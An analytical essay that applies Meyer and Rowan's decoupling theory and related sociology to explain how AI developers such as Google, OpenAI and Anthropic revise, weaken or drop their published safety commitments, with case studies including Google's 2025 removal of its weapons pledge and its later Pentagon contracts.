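# How AI developers weaken or withdraw safety commitments once they start to constrain

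## Decoupling, recoupling and the promises AI developers made

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised safety research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised to stop training or releasing a model if the right protections were not ready. No law required these promises. The companies wrote them themselves, for employees, customers, governments and a nervous public, and at first they had to do little to keep most of them, because the situations the promises covered had mostly not come up yet.

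Then some of those situations arose, and promises published on company websites began to affect which contracts a company could bid for or what it had to build before a launch. Several companies responded by deleting the promise, rewording it, making it depend on what their competitors were doing, or dissolving the team that was supposed to carry it out. The companies usually call these changes learning, while their critics call them backsliding. Sociologists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly in schools and hospitals, and their terms describe most of what happened.

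### Rules for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so much formal structure if it does not coordinate their work. The standard theory held that departments, policies and procedures exist for that purpose, but researchers who observed organisations kept finding rules that people routinely broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

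Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. In any modern society, people share beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, an accounting system or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted as the rational way to do things, whether or not anyone has checked that they work in the case at hand. The term does not imply that the beliefs are false. An organisation that adopts the expected structure can readily explain its conduct, and investors, staff, courts and officials are more willing to trust it. An organisation without that structure looks negligent, which can raise its insurance premiums and legal liability.

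One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. Whether or not anybody enforces it, a building needs the sign to avoid a charge of negligence or, at the extreme, closure by the state. Another is the economic forecast that a firm commissions and perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecast reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can point to it as proof that they were prudent.

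The trouble is that the expected structure often gets in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, they cost money, and rules from different sources contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan went through four ways out and found a defect in each:

- An organisation can refuse the rules, and lose the support that comes with them.
- It can follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, until people notice that it cannot manage those dealings.
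- It can admit cynically that its structure does not fit its work, which wrecks its legitimacy.
- It can promise reform, which amounts to conceding that the present arrangement is not legitimate.

On this account, organisations instead decouple, keeping the formal structure but letting daily work depart from it. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not watch it closely. They keep goals vague, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". They avoid collecting figures on results, neglect to implement programmes, and leave staff to sort out conflicts informally. Accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies help, because they tend to accept credentials and categories at face value rather than take on the extra trouble and unpredictability of checking. Inspection is the main threat to this arrangement because it publicly suggests that an organisation may not be doing what it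 claims.

None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good than harm. Their paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it ends by proposing comparisons and experiments that could test it. It therefore describes a mechanism but gives little indication of how often that mechanism operates.

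Meyer and Rowan placed organisations along a line. At one end are producers whose output customers can easily judge, and whose survival depends on efficiency. At the other are bodies such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise and whose survival depends on confidence. An AI developer seems to sit at both ends. Customers can find out in an afternoon whether a new model writes better code. It is much harder to tell whether a safety policy has prevented a catastrophe, because there may be nothing to see if it has. The part of the company that ships products therefore faces strong market pressure, while outsiders must take the safety part largely on trust. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, one would expect a gap between the written rules and the work in the safety part.

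A company can follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means–ends decoupling, to distinguish it from policy–practice decoupling, in which organisations adopt policies and do not follow them. They reviewed the research that followed Meyer and Rowan and argued that it had concentrated on the wrong gap, since most of it looked for policy–practice decoupling. They argued that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies require.

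A developer could keep its word by running every test in its safety framework (its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards) and writing up every result, yet protect nobody because the tests do not measure the danger. Where the link between means and ends is hard to see, Bromley and Powell expected an organisation's internal structures to grow more complex, reform to become permanent, and resources to be diverted from its main goals. An AI company that rewrites its safety framework every few months may therefore be weakening it, but the company may also be unable to tell whether its methods work and keep trying new ones.

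### When a loose rule tightens

Decoupled rules do not always stay decoupled. *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett's 2010 study in the *American Sociological Review*, describes one that tightened. Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States, which he called Costen. The rule was accountability, the idea that a school must answer for its pupils' results, with monitoring, rewards and penalties that often depend on test scores. Costen officially accepted the idea, but it had changed little in the classrooms. Earlier administrators had let teachers run their rooms as they saw fit, and the teachers had built their routines on that freedom.

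Then a new principal took accountability literally. She visited classrooms, monitored how teachers taught and graded, and pressed for uniform practice. Everyone at the school already knew the idea, but now someone with authority over the staff meant to apply it. The study's term for the result is recoupling, the process by which a formal rule that was mostly for show comes to govern real decisions.

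The teachers called it turmoil. They had relied on their routines to know what good work looked like and what they could expect from one another, and without those routines they no longer knew. In their distress, they came to oppose the principal openly and to describe the old, loose order as the one that had worked. A close study of one school cannot show how often recoupling happens or how often it goes badly, but it does show two things that bear on AI companies. A rule can tighten without any change in its wording, because somebody with power decides to enforce it. People who had organised their work around the rule's looseness then have a reason to want that looseness back.

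Pressure to recouple can also come from outside an organisation. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) studied system-based regulation in healthcare, in which a public regulator assesses how well an organisation governs itself instead of adding more or stricter rules. They found that a regulator working this way could identify forms of decoupling that earlier research had not recognised. They also found indications that recognising the gap helped the organisation to close it.

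### Re-decoupling

Re-decoupling means loosening a rule once it constrains, or is about to constrain, real decisions. The term extends decoupling and recoupling, which both have a research literature, but it does not appear to have one of its own and is not an established concept. If a promise never affected a company's business and was never going to, leaving it unused on a website is decoupling in the original sense, not re-decoupling.

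The definition includes the words "or is about to begin" because companies can foresee when a rule will constrain them. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold in its own policy has a strong reason to change the threshold before the model is finished, and a definition limited to rules that already constrain the developer would miss this case. Anticipatory re-decoupling is harder to prove, however, because anyone who alleges it has to show what the old rule would have stopped.

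Unlike the schools and hospitals, which fit Meyer and Rowan's picture of a rule that stays in place while practice drifts away from it, AI developers have often changed the rule itself and published the new text as a numbered version. One plausible reason is that a modern safety framework is specific enough to check. It names capabilities, tests and safeguards, which employees, journalists and competitors can compare with what the company does. Quietly ignoring such a document is therefore much riskier than amending it. A company can also leave the text unchanged and remove the people who would have applied it, which is the reverse of what happened at Costen.

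### What a promise needs in order to bind

A commitment is binding if it changes what a company does when the company would benefit from breaking it, whether or not a court could enforce it. This requires at least a trigger, a required action, people with the authority and resources to carry out that action, and some consequence for the company if it changes the rule.

A No Smoking sign can set a clear rule that is hard to withdraw and still not bind anyone. The trigger is somebody lighting a cigarette, and the required action is putting it out. An owner who takes the sign down risks a visit from the authorities. But if nobody in the building has the job of confronting smokers, or the standing to confront the owner, people go on smoking underneath it.

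In an AI company, the trigger might be a test result showing that a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. "If the model is dangerous" is a weak trigger because the company decides at the time what counts as dangerous. The action also needs to be specific, such as "do not release the model until these protections are running", because almost anything the company does could count as "taking appropriate measures". The people must include staff who can run the tests, with enough computing power and time before the launch date, and someone whose refusal the chief executive cannot override.

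Companies most often leave out anything that would make the commitment hard to change. This could be a required board vote, a notice period, a contract with a customer, or a statute. Publishing the commitment helps a little, since outsiders can see a change and complain, but a few days of bad press hurts a company much less than a delayed product. A promise with a clear trigger, a definite action and capable staff will constrain the company that made it, but if the company can easily amend the promise, it will probably last only until the first time keeping it would be expensive.

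### The promises

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles set out general aims and listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list of excluded applications in 2025.

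In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

That same month, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, with outsiders taking part, and to protect the models from theft.

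Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) followed in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic also promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but later made this pause commitment depend on the position of its rivals.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models from low to critical in several areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and barred the release of any model that still graded above medium with protections in place. OpenAI has since rewritten both the grades and the rules tied to them.

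At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level.

These promises varied widely in how much they specified. The White House commitments called for testing but did not say what result should stop a release. In the Seoul commitments, companies mostly promised to write more detailed commitments, and each could choose its own triggers. OpenAI's computing pledge included a specific figure, which is rare and useful, but the announcement gave no schedule for handing over the computing power and no way for an outsider to check. Google's principles were clear about what the company would not do but vague about when a given product fell under the ban. The RSP and the Preparedness Framework were the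 most complete, with thresholds, tests and consequences. All six did little to make the commitments hard to change. Anthropic's policy required its board to approve amendments, but the company kept the power to amend, as in the other five cases.

### Two promises that bound

It would be easy to conclude that none of this was ever more than public relations. Two episodes count against that.

In October 2018, four months after publishing its AI Principles, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. On its face, this is a case of a company giving up the chance of a large contract to keep a binding commitment it had written itself.

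The evidence is weaker than it looks from the contract's $10 billion value. Google gave a second reason in the same statement, that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. It also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to split the contract among several suppliers. Observers at the time considered Amazon the favourite, so Google gave up only a modest chance of winning, and it might have struggled to qualify anyway. Still, if Google did not take its principles seriously, it could have cited only the certifications. It cited the principles first, a few months after a staff revolt over military work, when employees were watching for this kind of contract. The most likely reading is that the principles were one real consideration among several, and that they mattered because of pressure from staff.

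Anthropic's case is stronger. Until May 2025, the company had released all its models under ASL-2, which required little beyond what a careful developer would do anyway. ASL-3 had existed on paper since September 2023, but Anthropic first activated it on 22 May 2025, with the launch of Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It said that it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models, and that it would apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

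As part of those safeguards, Anthropic ran additional AI systems, called classifiers, alongside the model to detect and block requests for help with such weapons. The classifiers take computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate users. Anthropic also tightened protection of the model's weights, the files of numbers an attacker would need to steal to copy it, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, at ASL-2, so it was drawing the distinction its policy called for rather than announcing an upgrade for all its models.

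This is recoupling in the sense of the school study. A written rule had gone unused for twenty months, then Anthropic developed a model that might have met its trigger, and the company changed its behavior in a more burdensome way as a result. However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged the test results and decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Shortly before the launch, it had also narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The rule changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, but not whether it did. Because the company judged its safeguards ready in time, it never had to apply the policy's pause commitment, which would have been far more burdensome.

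## How to tell re-decoupling from breach and from honest revision

News reports tend to use one word, usually "backsliding", for three different things. In a breach, a company breaks a rule but leaves it in force. In an honest revision, it changes a rule because the rule was badly made. In re-decoupling, it loosens a rule because the rule has begun to constrain it.

Breach, honest revision and re-decoupling call for different remedies. When a company breaches a rule, someone has to detect it and hold the company accountable. Honest revision fixes a rule that was badly made, and punishing a company for it would discourage others from fixing their own bad rules. The useful remedy for re-decoupling is to make the rule harder to loosen.

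### Breaking a rule that stays in force

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google had promised such documents in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which committed it to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant release more powerful than the existing frontier. The signatories intended those commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so they still applied. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Google also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models' risks.

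Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published the card two weeks after the launch. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It published the card on 16 April with a brief section on safety and added 17 pages on specific evaluations on 28 April, according to TIME. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

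A Google spokesperson called the suggestion that the company had reneged "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August the company said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Google's head of product for Gemini had given a more specific defence in April, saying that this was an "experimental" release, meant to collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that a card would follow at the production launch. That defence is weak because Google had, days earlier, opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

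Whether this was a breach depends on how one reads the promises. Neither text sets a deadline for a report, so Google could say that it published late and still kept its word. But most people would expect a promised report on a release to appear at about the time of the release, because a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use the model. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, made a narrower case in its *Open Letter Background Information*. It argued that Google had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and had explicitly broken its promise to explain outside involvement, because it would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. The second charge is better founded. Google did not answer until August, five months after the launch.

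Google never amended either promise, so this was at most a breach. But Google did set the missing deadline itself. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. A company that fills a gap in its promise with whatever timetable suits its launches has come close to revising the promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the letter asked Google to close the gap differently, by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it.

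In April 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitments cover only models beyond the existing frontier, so on that reading OpenAI had neither broken nor changed its commitments.

### Scoring the White House commitments

One late document doesn't show how often companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed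 that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and resolved the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, only because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in the other.

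These scores measure how well companies showed compliance, which is easier to assess than compliance itself. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, and the company may still have done the work. The method could also be generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned its point on child protection for partnering with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

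A good score is also a poor predictor of later compliance. Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, but less than three months after the cut-off date it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

Wang and colleagues were able to score every company against a text that stayed the same. If they had scored each company against its own safety framework, a company could have raised its score by weakening that framework. Detecting this requires comparing the old rule with the new one.

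### Five questions to ask of a change

A change in the text proves little by itself. The Seoul signatories expressly allowed for changes of approach as the science developed, on condition that they explained them publicly. Five questions help to sort the changes:

1. Had the rule altered a decision, or was it about to?
2. Did the change come as the constraint drew near?
3. Does the new text permit what the old text forbade?
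4. Does anything of equal strength replace what the company took out?
5. Did the company announce the change with reasons, and did someone other than the people it constrained approve it?

It is best to start by identifying a specific act that the old text prohibited and the new text permits, such as releasing a certain model without a certain safeguard. If there is no such act, the company has not loosened its rule and the rest of the analysis hardly matters.

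Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did much of this comparison for AI safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or trigger, who must act, how firmly they must act, what they must disclose, or what follows from a result. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

That is not the rate of re-decoupling. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. The comparison also covers only the wording, so it cannot show whether a commitment was about to constrain anyone. The coding needs an independent check because a Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first pass, and Zhu, the only human coder, individually reviewed about a third of the results.

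If a rule had never affected a decision and was not about to, deleting it only ends a case of ordinary decoupling. The best evidence that a rule was about to affect a decision usually comes from the company itself, such as a test result close to a threshold or a statement that the next model may cross it.

Replacements need a closer look than they usually get. Some commitments survive only in a companion document or in a list of recommendations that does not bind the company, so Zhu put these in a separate category. A company might also replace a ban on releasing certain models with a promise to publish a risk report about them. The report could be very informative, but it could not stop a launch as the ban could.

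Zhu found that for 64% of material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not identify which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general class of commitment is enough. The accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Companies had also replaced nine files with altered text without giving the new file a new version label. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that without change logs and stated reasons for changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

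A company can be candid about relaxing a rule, but the rule is still weaker. Some people argue that dropping a promise the company cannot keep is more honest than leaving it on the website. Stated reasons and independent approval help outsiders decide whether to believe the company's account of why it acted. Approval counts for less when it comes from an executive whose launch the old rule would have delayed.

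A company has re-decoupled if it loosens a rule as the rule starts to affect its plans and puts nothing of equal strength in its place. The term describes what the company did and when, so it can apply even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

### A better test that is easier to pass

Suppose a company has promised to add strong safeguards to any model that scores above 70% on a multiple-choice biology exam. Its staff find that the exam mostly tests recall of textbook facts, which would not be enough for a novice to do the laboratory work of making a weapon. The company replaces the exam with a trial in which some novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and others with only a search engine. Under the new rule, it must add the safeguards if the first group succeeds at least twice as often as the second. The next model scores 78% on the old exam. In the trial,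 the group with the model succeeds only 1.4 times as often, and the company releases the model without the safeguards.

The change looks like re-decoupling because the company made it just before the old rule would have constrained it, and can now do something it had forbidden itself to do. But the company also replaced an exam that did not measure the danger with a trial that does, which repaired what Bromley and Powell would call means–ends decoupling.

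The case therefore depends on whether the new rule is as strong as the old one, and a more accurate rule can still be weaker. The crude exam raised false alarms, which gave the company a margin of safety, whether or not anyone had planned it. A more accurate test with no margin of its own would inform the company better but make it less cautious.

The company's records could settle much of this. If staff wrote down the exam's fault a year earlier, and outside evaluators set the figure of "twice as often" before anyone ran the trial, the company has honestly revised a bad rule. If staff looked for faults only after they saw the 78%, and chose the figure after they saw the 1.4, the company has re-decoupled, even though the new test is better. The company's explanation is also much easier to believe if it has replaced tests that were too lenient.

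### A threshold that no model ever reaches

Now suppose another company promises to apply strong safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. It never changes that wording. Over three years it releases four models, each better at biology than the last, and each time it concludes that the help is not yet meaningful.

Most of the five questions don't help here, because the text has not changed. The company may be right that its models have not crossed the threshold. It may have found that a model did cross it and hidden the result, which would be a breach. Or the people who judge the results may have raised the standard for crossing it a little each time, perhaps without noticing, which would be re-decoupling by interpretation. The principal in Hallett's school tightened a rule without rewording it, and a company can loosen one in the same way, so comparing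 published versions would not reveal the change.

The questions become useful again if one treats the company's interpretation as the rule. Suppose the company wrote that its first model's help was not meaningful because the model could not work out why an experiment had failed. If the third model can do this, and the company now argues that novices would still lack the equipment, it is permitting what its earlier interpretation forbade, without announcing a change. Outsiders can see this only if the company publishes its reasoning for each model.

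Vague wording makes such drift easy. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even a simple accusation of breach can then become an argument about what the rule meant, as it did in a disputed case in California over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

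### Why timing does not reveal motive

Critics rely heavily on timing because it is easy to check. If a company relaxes a rule in March and in May releases a model that the old rule would have held back, it seems obvious that the company relaxed the rule to allow the release.

Honest repairs also cluster just before a launch, because people rarely examine a rule closely until they have to apply it. When staff first apply it to a real model, they may find that the test takes longer than the schedule allows, that two clauses contradict each other, or that the threshold covers harmless models. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of self-serving changes and 60% of honest ones come in the three months before a launch. Someone who thought a change equally likely to be self-serving or honest, and then learned that it came in those three months, should raise the probability that it was self-serving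 from 50% to only 57% (80/140). Timing is therefore weak evidence of motive unless the share of honest changes that come just before a launch is much smaller than the share of self-serving ones.

The direction of a company's changes over several years is better evidence. A badly made test can be too lenient as easily as too strict, so honest revision should tighten some rules. If every revision makes release easier, chance is a poor explanation. The pattern could still be innocent if the first versions all promised too much. A change may also have no single motive. A scientist may approve it because the old test was poor, and the chief executive because the launch is due.

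Sometimes the five questions do not settle how to classify a change. If the company keeps its test results private, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was about to constrain it. If it trades one kind of protection for another, such as a limit on release for better security around the model weights, there may be no common scale for comparing their strength. A revision that changes dozens of clauses has to be judged clause by clause, because it can contain both honest repairs and re-decoupling.

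## Deleting the promise: Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google loosened its pledge on weapons and surveillance in the simplest way, by deleting it. It published the pledge in June 2018 and removed it in February 2025. The old and new texts are both short and public, so the change is easier to check than a revision that rewords dozens of clauses.

### Project Maven and the four exclusions

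Google supplied Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, with software that picked out objects for human analysts to review, and described this work as non-offensive. More than 4,000 employees, according to Digital Trends, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". Dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

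Google gave way on the contract first. It said that it would not renew Maven, and about a week later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. After seven general objectives came four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
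- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies built for a purpose that breaches broadly recognised rules of international law and human rights.

This was much less than the staff had asked for. In the same post, Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

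The wording gave Google further discretion. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a cloud data centre or a language model, even if an army uses it to plan air strikes. Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. The list might not even have ruled out Maven, since one could argue that software which finds vehicles in a video only indirectly helps anyone to fire at them. Google did not say which surveillance norms it meant. The first exclusion was a balancing test, because Google would proceed with technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

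### Project Nimbus and the 2024 letter

Google cited its AI principles when it withdrew from the JEDI competition in 2018. But its cloud business kept growing, with governments and their armed forces among its customers. The best-known example is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement for Google and Amazon to supply cloud infrastructure and AI technology to Israel. Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. A statement of what Google intended is a weaker assurance than a limit on how the customer may use the technology.

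When Google bought DeepMind, now its main AI laboratory, in 2014, it promised not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes or surveillance. In May 2024, DeepMind staff drafted a letter calling on Google to end its contracts with military organisations, and about 200 people, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed it. TIME reported on the letter that August, and the Arabic-language technology site البوابة التقنية summarised the report in *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024). The signatories said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to deny military customers access to its technology and set up an internal body to prevent such access in future.

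Four employees told TIME that Google had given no meaningful answer. Google told the magazine that it was keeping to its principles, which may well have been true given how it had worded them. The signatories thought that any military work conflicted with the principles, but in 2018 Pichai had declined to rule such work out. The principles excluded certain kinds of technology but did not exclude any kind of customer.

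### What replaced the list

Google published the new principles on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind. They set out three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that Google had removed the four exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency back to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

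| Subject | Google's rule from June 2018 | Google's rule from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Excluded, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | The same weighing, applied to all work |
| Weapons | Excluded if their principal purpose is to injure people | No specific rule; Google weighs benefits against risks |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule; Google weighs benefits against risks |
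| International law and human rights | Excluded if the technology's purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google says its work will stay consistent with those principles |

The weakest of the four exclusions in 2018 already included the weighing test, and Google in effect extended it to weapons and surveillance. Under the old list, an engineer whose manager proposed a missile guidance system could object that Google did not make weapons, however useful this one might be. The manager can now reply that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Google itself decides whether they do.

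The sentence about international law partly replaces the deleted pledge, since surveillance that breaches accepted norms will often also breach human rights law. But the laws of war allow armed forces to use most weapons, so a company can follow the law and still build many of those weapons.

### Google's reasons and the replies

Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. They noted that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks for AI since 2018. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and said companies and governments should work together to support national security.

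The spread of AI and the arrival of common frameworks are good reasons to rewrite a set of principles, but they do not explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. The 2018 text already made allowance for general-purpose tools. Google now bases its annual AI report on a framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is a voluntary method for managing risk and does not list forbidden uses. The argument about competition does explain the deletion, because someone who thinks democracies need the best AI in their armed forces will regard a ban on weapons as a mistake. But that is an objection to the rule's purpose, and Google had not shown that the rule was failing to achieve it.

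The next day, the American privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced the commitments, and called on Google to honour them. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, also criticised the company for reversing its position on military uses.

The fullest reply came later from Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on safety at DeepMind and resigned in June 2026. Hassabis had said in an interview after the update that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Turner pointed out in Transformer, an AI news outlet, that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), makes a further objection to the weighing test. He argued that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself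 out of it later, and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it".

### Was the list too blunt?

There is a fair case that Google's pledge was flawed. It did not distinguish between a missile aimed at a city and one built to shoot that missile down. It may also have done little to limit the military use of AI, because other companies took up the work that Google gave up. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now sells Maven, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the system has helped to select targets in the Iran conflict with support from Anthropic's Claude. The pledge's "principal purpose" test also suits a single-purpose machine better than a model that an officer can use for both budget memos and target lists.

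Turner accepted part of this. Early in 2026 he wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, with two members from Google's cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by up to ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed when they did.

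Turner says specialists in military and surveillance law thought well of the draft. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Turner is a party to the dispute, and the Pentagon might have refused his terms. Still, his draft shows that Google could have replaced its blunt ban with a precise one, for example by adding an exception for missile defence if the problem was that the list covered it.

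### The contracts since 2025

In July 2025 Google won a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's digital and AI office, as Kelly (2025), a Google vice-president, announced. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed similar contracts. The news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information, so they go well beyond the sale of finished software.

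That December, Google agreed to put a government version of its Gemini models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the platform serves 3 million approved civilian and military staff.

An agreement on classified work followed on 27 April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google said it had amended an existing contract. The terms are less certain, because they come from a report in The Information that cites one unnamed person. According to Reuters' account of that report, published in Business Standard as *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the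 government asks. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Lawyers doubt that the clause on surveillance and weapons restricts anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that "should not" signals disapproval, and that the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder contrasted Google's terms with OpenAI's agreement of February 2026, under which OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own safety systems. Axios' *Congress stalls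 on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also described Google's terms as more permissive.

Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It regards providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms as a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, has since listed Google in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* as one of eight companies supplying AI for "lawful operational use".

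Google still turns down some military work. Turner mentions that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. No one has publicly established that Google's models choose targets.

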